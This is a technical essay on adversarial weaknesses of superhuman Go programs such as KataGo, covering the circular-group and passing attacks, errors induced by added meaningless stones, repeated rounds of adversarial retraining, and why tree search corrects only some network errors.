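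One reader objected to the post's conclusion because the players used a strategy that a program had found with a great deal of computation. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. Either way, Pelrine's games show that a person can understand the weakness and apply it in new positions.

### The earlier attack, which relied on passing

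Wang, Gleave and colleagues had first found a different way to beat KataGo. A game ends when both players pass. In games between people, the players then agree which stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules the researchers used, a program scores the board almost as it stands. KataGo gets no points for an area where the attacker still has stray stones, unless the attacker could not capture KataGo's stones there even if KataGo never answered another move.

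The attacker took one corner for itself and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, evaluated the game as won and passed. The attacker then passed too and won on the count. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but the attacker then passed and won by about 86.

Some people objected that KataGo had really won. They argued that a human player might pass in the same position, and that KataGo might have learned, or been set up, to play like one. The team replied that it had switched off all of KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on these rules. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used them, depending on which minor rule differences one ignores.

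The reply is right that KataGo lost by the rules it was playing, but the result is minor. Any human referee would have given KataGo the game, and even with only eight playouts per move it lost just 15% of the time. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until passing was harmless, the attacker lost every game. They then repeated the training against this protected KataGo and found the attack on circular groups. This attack doesn't depend on the scoring, because the attacker captures the stones. It also works when KataGo may pass freely, as it could in all the games in the table above.

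### Counting round and round

Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, wrote that he had tested ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier, before the attack, and that both had "tons of trouble" with circular groups. He believes the networks count liberties and eyes in a way that works for most shapes but fails for circular ones.

The network can count the liberties of a straight chain of stones by passing a running total along it in both directions, adding each stone's own liberties on the way. At any stone, the totals arriving from the two directions plus the stone's own liberties give the correct count, because each liberty reaches the stone by only one route. The same method works for a group with branches if the network corrects for empty points that touch the group on more than one side.

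A ring has no end where the totals can stop, so they count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 24 stones has four liberties. Each convolution moves both totals one stone further, so after 24 convolutions each has gone round once and includes all four liberties, for a combined count of eight. After 72 convolutions they have gone round three times, and the combined count is 24. A 40-block network has 81 convolutions, which is enough for this in principle, although it presumably uses only some of them for counting.

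Miscounting eyes may mislead the network more than miscounting liberties. A group with many liberties is strong, but whether it lives still depends on its neighbours, whereas a group with two eyes lives regardless. If the network counts a ring's only eye twice, it will rate the ring as permanently alive, which would fit KataGo's 99% confidence.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it has already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Wu thinks it had little reason to learn this. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Many rings also live by accident. Normally an eye is false if the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it. In a ring, those stones may still be connected around the ring, which makes the eye real. So the network is often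 right that a ring is safe even when its count is wrong.

### How well the explanation has held up

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea but had no direct confirmation of the counting mechanism. The evidence so far comes from three kinds of test.

Wu edited many misjudged positions so that the ring no longer closed but the group inside stayed surrounded. The misjudgment went away, whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. Wang, Gleave and colleagues got the same result by editing one stone or two adjacent stones without changing the liberties, the best move or the winner. This is strong evidence that the closed ring causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts anything twice.

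The researchers also compared the network's activations for closed and broken rings. A few channels in the 26th of about 41 layers differed over the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared KataGo's network with a later one that had trained on rings. These channels hardly reacted when the ring was already broken and the researchers changed a stone that didn't matter. The channels may only pass on a mistake that earlier layers make, and nobody has yet decoded a liberty count from them.

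Wu argued that convolutional networks naturally learn this kind of counting because they pass information only from neighbour to neighbour, but he did not know whether a transformer would do better. To test this, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained one in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. It had 16 layers, learned from its own games, and beat professionals in two games out of three. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 playouts. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 playouts.

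So convolutions are not necessary for the weakness. This counts against part of Wu's account, but a transformer could also learn to add up liberties along a group and make the same mistake in a ring. His point about rare training examples also still holds. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself has no opponent who builds rings on purpose. They could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

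### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. He also spent several hours adding pairs of examples by hand, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or of eyes that looked false but were real. Within two months, the network's judgment of many such positions had changed greatly, which supports his view that it had seen too few of them.

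By May 2023 the original attacker won 5.9% of its games against the new network without search, and none of 400 games at 1,600 playouts. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half the computation of its first training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 playouts. It still used a ring, but built it in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the first, continued the contest against KataGo's newer networks. They also tried two defences of their own, a longer course of training against attackers and the transformer. These are the win rates, including the first team's result against the network of May 2023:

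| Defended program | Attacker | Program's playouts | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Builds larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
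| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, the attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but doing so would break the rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. The mistake is hard to explain, because KataGo's inputs mark moves that this rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack weakens quickly as KataGo's playouts increase. In February 2024 Wu added positions from it, and from the newest ring attack, to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network was trained on these positions and still lost 56%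 of its games to the attacker that builds larger rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their own defence, Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 network and trained KataGo and an attacker in turn. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the current attacker and the rest against itself, until it could beat that attacker. The attacker then trained until it could win again or reached its compute limit. After nine rounds, the final KataGo network beat all eight earlier attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 playouts.

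A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted that KataGo would learn to defend against rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget the old lesson while learning the new one, in an endless cycle. KataGo did keep losing to new variations, but it did not forget the old ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this retention to the training data, which still included games from every earlier round.

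The attackers made small changes to the size and place of the ring and the shape of the group inside, and a person finds all of these variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring, whereas a player who knows to count each liberty once can do so for a ring of any length. ELF's trouble with ladders looked similar, since it seemed to learn them length by length.

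The training made KataGo harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker without access to the intermediate networks, using less than 5% of the computation that KataGo's side had used. This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 playouts, but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker, in the same situation, had quickly learned to win at higher playouts too.

Defending against any one known attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The researchers therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program continue to learn while someone is attacking it.

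The newest KataGo version they attacked is the network of May 2024. KataGo's transformer networks of 2026 use a different architecture, but the experiment with the 16-layer transformer suggests that the architecture alone won't protect them. If these networks judge circular groups better, the improvement will probably have come from the positions they trained on.

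## Blunders induced by one or two meaningless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from finished games in which a Go program judged the position or chose its move correctly. They added one or two stones that should make no difference and checked whether the program still got it right. In most games, they found at least one position where it did not. This is a much smaller intervention than building a ring against KataGo, which takes an opponent a hundred moves or more.

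Lan and colleagues distinguish these errors from the ones programs make in ordinary play with ladders and large endangered groups. A program that misreads a ladder has trouble with the position from the start. In these tests, the program handles the original position correctly and errs only after the stones are added, so the original position can't simply have been too difficult for it.

### What makes a stone meaningless

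The researchers changed positions in two ways. In the two-stone version, they added one black and one white stone, as if each player had made one more move. In the one-stone version, they added a stone of either colour and had the other player pass. Both versions leave the same player to move.

A stone is meaningless if it does no more for its owner than a pass. Nobody can prove who is ahead in the middle of a game, so Lan and colleagues used a strong program, KataGo's 40-block network with 800 playouts, to judge this. They call it the examiner. They counted a stone as meaningless if adding it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-stone version, each stone had to meet this condition alone, and the pair together also had to change the estimate by at most 0.1.

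The researchers also allowed stones only in settled territory, excluding every point where KataGo's ownership prediction was between −0.8 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). A stone deep inside either player's territory normally wastes a turn, and people can see this quickly.

The added stones might mislead the examiner too, because it relies on the same kind of network as the programs it judges. The examiner therefore receives the best move from the original position as a hint. It evaluates the perturbed position as it stands and again after that move, then keeps whichever result is better for the player to move.

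Suppose the examiner rates the original position at 0.95 for Black. On the perturbed board, its search misses Black's winning move and returns 0.30. After Black plays that move, the examiner rates White's chances at 0.06, or 0.94 for Black. It keeps 0.94, which is within 0.1 of 0.95, so the two positions count as equivalent.

With the hint, KataGo can be used to check its own evaluations. Taking the higher of the two estimates corrects one that is too low for the player to move, but not one that is too high.

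### Value attacks and policy attacks

A value attack is meant to make the tested program misjudge who is winning. On the original board, the program's estimate must be within 0.15 of the examiner's. On the perturbed board, the two must differ by at least a threshold, which was 0.5 or 0.7 in most tests. For example, if the examiner gives Black 0.90 before the change and 0.88 after it, the program must give Black at least 0.75 on the original board. The attack then succeeds at the 0.5 threshold if the program's estimate falls to 0.38 or lower, and at the 0.7 threshold if it falls to 0.18 or lower.

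A policy attack aims to make the program choose a losing move. A position often has several good moves, so a different choice is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers therefore used the examiner to measure how much each choice lowers the winning chances. The program's choice may lower them by at most 0.15 on the original board and must lower them by at least 0.5 or 0.7 on the perturbed board. The search skips positions in which the player to move has too little chance of winning for such a drop.

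Lan and colleagues added two conditions to make the mistakes easy for people to check. The original move must still be good on the perturbed board, and the new move must also be bad on the original board. A person can then compare the same two moves on either board.

### Searching a game from the end

A game lasts about 300 moves, with about 150 legal moves in an average position. Checking whether each of those is meaningless with 800 playouts would take 300 × 150 × 800 = 36 million network evaluations. About 600,000 perturbed positions per game would remain, and searching each with the examiner would take another 480 million evaluations. The researchers found a shortcut for each stage.

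The first stage of the attack starts at the last position and works backwards. If a stone still gains something late in the game, it probably gained something one move earlier too, when the point was just as open. The attack therefore reuses its verdict on each point for the previous position, and runs a full examiner search only where a quick evaluation contradicts it.

The shortcut for the second stage is a short piece of algebra. Write V for the examiner's estimate, v for the tested program's, s for the original position and s′ for the perturbed one. A value attack at the lower threshold needs |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5, while equivalence needs |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. It follows that

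|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner computes V(s) only once for each original position, and computing v(s′) takes a single network evaluation when the program plays without search. If the examiner values the original position at 0.90 and the program values the perturbed one at 0.60, for example, the gap is 0.30, so the attack can drop this candidate without running the examiner on it. This test removes more than 99% of the candidates.

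Against KataGo's network, the policy attack at the higher threshold covered about 232,000 perturbed positions per game but called the examiner for only 707. This took about 0.8 million network evaluations, instead of the 186 million needed to examine every position.

The attack tries one stone first, then two, and stops at its first success. A 90% success rate therefore means that in 90% of games the program fails on at least one of hundreds of thousands of perturbed positions, not that a random wasted stone has a 90% chance of misleading it. The easiest test against KataGo, the value attack at 0.5, went through about 6,150 perturbed positions per game.

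### The move at E1

The main example comes from one of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Black is to move and can kill a white group by playing at E1, which KataGo does with 50 playouts. The researchers then added stones at B19, on the opposite edge of the board, and at P1, ten columns to the right of E1. With the same number of playouts, KataGo now played E11, which saves four black stones but lets the much more valuable white group live.

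An amateur can see that E1 is the bigger move, since neither added stone affects the white group. KataGo's search missed it because the added stones led the network to give E1 too low a prior.

### Four programs without search

Lan and colleagues ran the attacks on the networks of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, a Taiwanese program. They used 99 games: 19 from AlphaGo Zero's self-play, 20 between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, 20 between Master and human champions, and 20 each from the finals of two professional tournaments. Master is the version of AlphaGo that won 60 online games in January 2017. The table gives the share of games in which each attack succeeded, first with one stone and then with two:

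| Network | Value attack, 0.5 | Value attack, 0.7 | Policy attack, 0.5 | Policy attack, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% / 100% | 86% / 94% | 70% / 92% | 55% / 82% |
| Leela Zero | 90% / 98% | 70% / 84% | 92% / 97% | 75% / 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% / 100% | 65% / 87% | 93% / 97% | 77% / 88% |
| CGI | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 87% / 96% | 75% / 89% |

At a threshold of 0.9, which means a swing such as 95% to 5%, the two-stone attacks on KataGo still succeeded in 62% of games for value and 48% for policy. When the researchers dropped the rule about settled territory, the two-stone policy attack on KataGo at a threshold of 0.7 succeeded in every game of the four sets they tried, compared with 80% to 100% of games, depending on the set, when the rule applied.

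Stronger programs did not always have more robust value networks. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 playouts, yet the researchers ranked KataGo's value network third in robustness, behind Leela Zero's and ELF's. The number of positions the attack had to try at the lower threshold gives the same order, with 37,500 for Leela Zero, 11,100 for ELF, about 6,150 for KataGo and 40 for CGI.

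For the policy networks, they found that robustness did follow strength. KataGo's network clearly held up best, especially in the one-stone test. The order among the other three is much less certain, because their results differ by only a few percentage points and Leela Zero did worst in the two-stone test, at 0.7. They also remark that the policy is generally harder to attack than the value, which fits KataGo and CGI better than the other two.

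A finding by Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* may explain KataGo's uneven result. They found that AlphaZero's training method produced policy and value predictions that contradicted each other in many positions, and that the value function generalised poorly even where the policy played optimally. Their modified training reduced the contradictions by up to 76% and the value function's generalisation error by up to 50%. They did not test whether this training helps KataGo against added stones.

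The attacks worked on games of every level, including amateur games from the Fox server, but were least successful on the games between Master and human champions. Lan and colleagues suspected that one-sided games are harder to attack because the winner is obvious and a single bad move can't lose the game. To test this, they had KataGo's 40-block network with 800 playouts play its 20-block network, and varied the weaker side's playouts from 5 to 1,600. When the weaker side had 5 playouts, the one-stone policy attack failed all 20 times. It succeeded more often as the weaker side got more playouts and the games became closer.

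### What search repairs

Programs do not normally play without search, so the more important test gave KataGo some playouts. It used only the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and the lower threshold of 0.5. The table shows the number of games in which the attack succeeded:

| Playouts per move | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) | 16 (84%) | 19 (100%) |
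| 5 | 17 (89%) | 18 (95%) | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) |
| 10 | 17 (89%) | 18 (95%) | 18 (95%) | 19 (100%) |
| 25 | 16 (84%) | 17 (89%) | 15 (79%) | 19 (100%) |
| 50 | 10 (53%) | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) | 13 (68%) |

According to the abstract, two added stones made KataGo play a losing move in 58% of these games at 50 playouts. In the table, however, the rate of losing moves is 68%, and 58% is the rate of misjudged positions. Both are rough estimates because there were only 19 games. A result of 13 out of 19 (68%) is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 85%.

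The one-stone policy attack succeeded more often with five playouts than with none, and Lan and colleagues concluded that a very short search is even less robust than the network alone. The difference was three games, so it may be chance, but there is a plausible mechanism. Without search, the program goes wrong only if the policy network prefers a bad move. With five playouts, it can also go wrong when the policy network is right, because one or two bad value estimates are enough to move the remaining playouts to another move.

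The one-stone policy attack succeeded in 15 games when KataGo used 25 playouts and in 4 when it used 50, while the two-stone attack fell only from 19 games to 13. More search clearly helps, and the single-stone errors might be nearly gone by 100 or 200 playouts. Errors after two stones last longer, and the researchers show an example at 100 playouts. They published no success rates for more than 50.

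The amount of computation was probably one reason. At 50 playouts, the policy attack evaluated about 89,500 positions per game with KataGo and 41,700 with the examiner. If these are full searches of 50 and 800 playouts, the total is about 38 million network evaluations per game, compared with 0.7 million when KataGo plays without search. The shortcut saves less computation in this test because far more candidates pass it and reach the examiner.

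### What amateurs could confirm

Lan and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen examples with three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan.

The amateurs first looked at the original board and the added stones. They quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and agreed on the rest after more thought and discussion. One of the harder cases was a white stone at J3 that captures a black stone at J2, which gains White something but not enough to change the winner. The definition of "meaningless" therefore covers some moves that gain points, as long as the game is not close enough for those points to matter.

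The second check tested whether the amateurs could recognise the program's mistakes. They saw both boards, with the program's original move and its new one. They recognised the new move as a losing mistake in every case when the program had played without search, but in only 70% of cases when it had used search. Search steers the program away from obviously bad moves, so the remaining errors are subtler. In the example with 100 playouts, White should have saved several stones. They die after KataGo's move, but this is hard for a person to work out.

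The abstract overstates this as well. It says that 90% of the examples led the program to play an obviously inferior move, but that figure comes from the first check.

The amateurs also had more help than a player would get in a game, because they saw the good move next to the bad one and only had to say which was better. Lan and colleagues write that without this hint people might be unsure whether the program's move was bad. In a case like E1 the hint hardly matters, since killing a large group is an obvious aim. For the subtler errors, the check shows that an amateur can recognise the mistake after seeing the better move, but it doesn't show that they could find that move alone.

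The researchers also tested the attack on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. Because NoGo has no human experts, they replaced the amateur judges with an older type of search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the tested network. In 10 of 20 self-play games on a 9 by 9 board, the attack found a losing move that this much weaker program could identify as wrong, so the errors are not limited to Go.

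### Why the last move matters so much

Lan and colleagues noticed that many policy attacks worked because the programs relied heavily on the most recent move. In the E1 example, White's last real move was E3, two points away. When E3 is given as the latest move, the network chooses E1 without any search. The added stones push E3 two places back in the list of recent moves, and the network no longer considers moves in that area.

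AlphaGo Zero's network receives the last eight board positions and KataGo's the last five moves, although the best move in Go almost never depends on how the stones got there, with kos the main exception. According to David Wu, quoted in the chess programming forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, such inputs are useful because a search much stronger than the network alone chooses the moves during self-play. The recent moves are therefore evidence about what matters in the position, and a network can predict the next move better by treating them as good moves.

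Wu gives the example of a hallway with a lever at each end, only one of which is worth pulling. A network that can't tell which lever is better has to guess at every step. If its input shows that a deep search just chose a step to the left, it should prefer left again, because the search probably reached the levers and compared them. This keeps the program from walking back and forth.

The added stones violate this assumption. In the E1 example, according to the move list, Black answered E3 with a worthless stone at the edge and White replied with another. Two strong players would do that only if nothing urgent remained near E3. If the network has learned to reason from the history in this way, it would sensibly give E1 a low prior, even though the history is false. Lan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what they saw when E3 was the latest move.

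They tested a simple remedy, which was to make a second move list for each position that left the same stones on the board but placed two earlier moves last. Where the new order was legal, the program averaged the priors from the two lists. Against KataGo without search, this lowered the success of the one-stone policy attack from 16 games to 11 (58%) and that of the two-stone attack from 19 to 17 (89%). This was a better result than KataGo's with 25 playouts, and it requires only one extra network evaluation.

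The remedy left most of the two-stone errors in place, but this is weak evidence that the move history explains only part of the problem, because half of the averaged result still comes from the misleading order. Suppose that order gives E11 a prior of 0.90 and E1 a prior of 0.02, while the new order gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The averages are 0.60 for E11 and 0.31 for E1, so the program still plays E11, the wrong move, even though the new order alone favors E1. Showing the network the board with no recent moves would better separate the effect of the move history from other causes. The researchers reported the remedy only for policy attacks, so it is also unclear how far the move history explains the misjudged winning chances.

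### Whether an opponent could use this

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which describes the circular-group attack, argues that these positions are unrealistic because their move history implies that KataGo chose a poor move on its previous turn. An attacker who could force KataGo to do that would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The objection is sound for match play. In both versions of the attack, KataGo is to move in the original position and again after the stones appear, so in between it must have either placed a worthless stone or passed. An opponent therefore can't bring about the position alone. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that they can identify such positions but cannot steer a game towards them.

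They objected in turn that the rival attack won only because of a scoring rule. This was true of its first version but not of the circular-group attack.

Wu's explanation also suggests why the errors may do little harm inside a search. The tree contains many lines in which a player has just wasted a move, and the network will misjudge some of them. But accuracy matters most along the line of best play, where the assumption about good moves holds. In a line that starts with a blunder, the opponent only has to play well enough to show that it was a blunder.

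The weakness is more relevant to people who use KataGo to review amateur games. Amateurs play pointless moves in settled territory, sometimes one after the other, and then ask the program for the best move. A review that uses few playouts per position is close to the experiment's conditions, but no one has measured how often such moves lead it to a wrong answer.

### Fifty playouts and a fallible judge

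Fifty playouts is less than a tenth of what KataGo uses in the full searches it learns from. A commenter in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 put the usual number in competitions at high millions or tens of millions per move. Lan and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was superhuman with 50. For KataGo itself, the team behind the circular-group attack put the superhuman level at about 128 playouts, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares the network without search to a top-100 European player. KataGo was therefore very strong in these tests, but perhaps not stronger than the best humans.

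No published test seems to have repeated the attack with more playouts or against KataGo's newer networks, and doing so would require changing the method. When the tested program is KataGo, the examiner uses the same network with 800 playouts, and an error counts only if the examiner detects it, so errors that both make are missed. The study therefore finds only errors that a longer search or the examiner's hint can correct. It could not have found KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups, which persists at far higher playouts.

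Using a different program as the examiner might not help much. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* says all current network-based Go programs make the same large errors in the same circular-group positions.

An exact solver avoids this problem, but only for positions it can solve. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared a newer KataGo network with such a solver on 22 endgame puzzles that White, moving first, wins by half a point with perfect play. The network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 playouts. As the playouts increased to 102,400, its success rate rose and then fell, and in one puzzle KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one as the search went on.

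These puzzles show that an examiner with 800 playouts can be wrong when half a point decides the game. It might then accept an added stone as meaningless even though the stone changes the winner, and the amateurs could easily miss that too. This probably affects few of the examples, because the typical mistake is about whether a whole group lives. Such errors would matter most in close endgames, which the attack reaches first because it works backwards from the end of the game.

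The experiment is cleaner in chess, where some positions are equivalent by the rules, so no examiner has to confirm it. For instance, rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights produces an equivalent position. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, at 400 playouts, on 200,000 randomly generated positions of that kind. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the program's estimates for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. In one example, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated winning chances by 69%.

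The failures are rare among random positions. With 1,600 playouts, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies the positions with the largest differences found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. This matches the Go results, in which nearly every game contains an error but the attack may have to try thousands of positions to find it.

In the chess experiment, an eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 playouts, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The relation was nearly linear on a log-log plot. If this trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take about 160 to 6,000 times as many playouts.

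## Why search repairs only some of these errors

More search helps Go programs a lot in some of these cases and very little in others. With just fifty playouts, KataGo made fewer errors after meaningless stones were added, and extra playouts improved ELF OpenGo's ladder play. But KataGo still chose one losing move after 500,000 playouts, and it lost most games to the circular-group attack even with 10 million.

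### Four questions about an error

Four questions about an error predict fairly well whether more playouts will correct it:

- Is the prior or the value wrong? If only the prior is wrong, a single playout on the right move shows that the move is good. If the value is wrong too, that playout returns another wrong estimate.
- How many moves lie between the position and the proof? The proof is the first position that the network judges correctly, which may come well before the actual capture.
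- How many sensible branches lie on the way? A search can follow a line with one reasonable move per turn much further than a line with eight.
- Does self-play produce such positions? If it does, training will eventually correct the network, and the search has less to repair.

The answers differ a good deal between the cases:

| Case | Mainly wrong | Moves to the proof | Sensible moves on the way | Produced by self-play |
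|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder on the board, no ladder inputs | Value | Up to about 60 | One or two per turn | Yes, but seldom played to the end |
| Ladder that starts a few moves later | Prior, then value | A few, plus the ladder | Many at first, then one or two | Sometimes |
| Race in problem 120 | Value | 35 or more | Many | Almost never without special training |
| Circular group | Value | Often many | Many, including moves elsewhere | In fewer than one game in a thousand |
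| One or two added stones | Prior or value | Usually few | Few | Hardly ever with that move history |

### The wait for a first playout

The constants in Wu's paper show how much a low prior disadvantages a move in search. PUCT's bonus for rarely tried moves has a coefficient of 1.1, and the penalty on untried moves is about 0.2 once the moves already tried hold nearly all of the prior.

Suppose that one favourite move has received almost every playout, so that its average equals the position's average. After N playouts, an untried move with prior P has a bonus of 1.1 × P × √N. It gets its first playout when this outweighs the penalty:

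1.1 × P × √N > 0.2, so N > 0.033 / P²

| Prior of the good move | Playouts before it is first tried |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4 |
| 0.01 | about 330 |
| 0.001 | about 33,000 |

A prior ten times smaller makes the wait a hundred times longer. The calculation leaves out the favourite's own bonus, which matters in short searches. If the favourite has a prior of 0.9, including its bonus raises the first two figures to about 16 and 490 but hardly changes the third.

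The penalty causes most of the delay. Without it, a move with a prior of 0.001 would get its first playout after about 900 playouts instead of 33,000. But the penalty also keeps the search from using playouts on the hundred or more legal moves that really are bad. Wu removes it only at the root, and only in the training searches that mix noise into the priors.

When the value network correctly judges the position after a move, the first playout of that move is enough to correct the error. In the E1 example from the previous section, KataGo probably needed only that playout to find the right move.

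Search can miss a winning move even with many playouts. In the thread *AI misses move of the year*, Fairbairn posted a position from a professional game that Pak Cheong-hwan won with a sacrifice. The coaches of the Korean national squad had named the sacrifice the best move of 2020, partly because an unnamed program had missed it. Another user, jlt, ran a 15-block KataGo network for 200,000 playouts, and it did not find the move either.

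A third user, Pio2001, ran KataGo on a phone. It first searched the sacrifice after 8,900 playouts and gave it a 16.9% chance of winning, against 73.9% for its top move. When he played the sacrifice on the board, KataGo immediately rated White as winning. When he took it back, KataGo again rated the sacrifice as terrible. The proof was evidently only a few moves further on, but the search had not reached it because the first estimate was so poor. The two moves were 1.14 apart on the scale from −1 to 1, and a move rated that much worse, with a prior of 0.01, gets about nine playouts out of a million.

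Wu confirmed that older networks have trouble with the sacrifice and said newer ones should find it. He also suggested a stronger defence for Black, after which KataGo chose a different move for White.

### Fifty-four playouts out of a million

After its first playout, a move competes on its average value and its shrinking bonus. If it looks 0.2 worse than the favourite, it gets another playout only when its bonus exceeds 0.2. With a prior of 0.01, it collects this many:

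| Playouts in the whole search | Playouts on the move |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 17 |
| 1 million | 54 |
| 10 million | 173 |

Each playout adds one position to the tree. If a search of a million playouts gives only 54 to the move that starts a 60-move ladder, it reads at most 54 moves and doesn't reach the end of the ladder. If half of those 54 go to side branches, it reads only 27 moves. The number of playouts the move receives grows with the square root of the total, so reading twice as far takes four times as many playouts in total.

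At 500,000 playouts, the same formula gives 38. That would be too few for many ladders, which fits the blunder KataGo still made after a search of that length, although nobody published the priors in that position. The moves in these examples can also be played immediately, whereas a decision several moves ahead starts with only a fraction of the playouts, as in the Leela Zero positions where the ladder came later.

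### Why the positions on the way give no warning

A playout returns the network's estimate of the position it has just added, which doesn't show how the line will end. If the network rates all 54 positions along a chase as 0.2 worse than the favourite move, the average stays 0.2 worse. The search would get the same values for a move that really is bad.

In a ladder with a breaker at the far end, the fleeing group looks lost after 10 moves and after 40, but is safe once it connects to the breaker. KataGo's estimates gave just as little warning in the circular-group games.

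Whether search corrects the error therefore depends more on how far it must read to reach a position the network evaluates correctly than on how far away the capture is. Better training can reduce how far it must read without any change to the search, as it did for the later Leela Zero networks in xela's ladder test.

In MKyle's thread, a user called chut suggested that human players who recognise a ladder give top priority to reading it to the end, and treat the winning chances at positions along the way as undefined until then. PUCT has no such rule and lowers a move's exploration bonus with every playout, even if the line is unfinished.

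Coquelin and Munos designed a tree of choices to show how slow search can be in the worst case. They studied UCT, an older relative of PUCT that also combines averages with a bonus for rarely tried moves but uses no priors. In their tree, the wrong choice gives a much higher reward near the root, and the best result lies at the bottom. They proved that the time UCT needs grows hyper-exponentially with the tree's depth. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) uses this tree as a test. A ladder has a similar shape for the player who must run, but it is far from the worst case because there are few sensible moves and a network usually gives them reasonable priors.

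### The delay after the proof

Finding the proof doesn't change the decision at once, because the search has to outweigh all the earlier wrong estimates. Suppose the favourite has an average of 0.6 after a million playouts, and the second-best move has 0.4. The search now finds that the opponent can refute the favourite, and every further playout through it returns −1. The favourite's average falls to 0.4 after *m* more playouts, where:

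(600,000 − m) / (1,000,000 + m) = 0.4, so m ≈ 143,000

The real delay can be longer, because the opponent's refutation may lie several moves deep, and the search has to correct the average of each position in between. If a program plays the move with the most playouts, the second move also has to overtake the first, which would take more than a million further playouts here. In his match tests, Wu had KataGo and Leela Zero choose by a lower confidence bound instead, which is a move's average value minus a margin for uncertainty. The second move then no longer needs to overtake the first in playouts, but the search still has to correct the averages.

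Averaging is still useful because individual estimates are noisy, and a search that relied only on the best value it found could choose its move based on one bad estimate.

### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured this kind of failure in chess, using UCT. They define a search trap as a position that a player reaches by a mistake, after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. A trap's level is the number of moves in that forced win. They found traps of level 5 or less in about 12% of positions from move 47 of grandmaster games, counting each side's moves separately.

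A move into a trap should have a value close to −1. For a level-3 trap, UCT valued this move at −0.012 and the move it ranked highest at 0.020. For a level-7 trap the values were 0.004 and 0.011, so the search could hardly distinguish a forced loss from its top-ranked move.

They then started the search inside the trap, so that no playout could go elsewhere, and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needed for the proof. In the level-3 trap, the estimate quickly fell to −1. In the deeper traps, it stayed above −0.15, although a few runs did find the level-7 win. The search went deep enough in the level-7 trap, but it spent nearly 95% of its time more than seven moves deep, in lines that looked promising and didn't matter.

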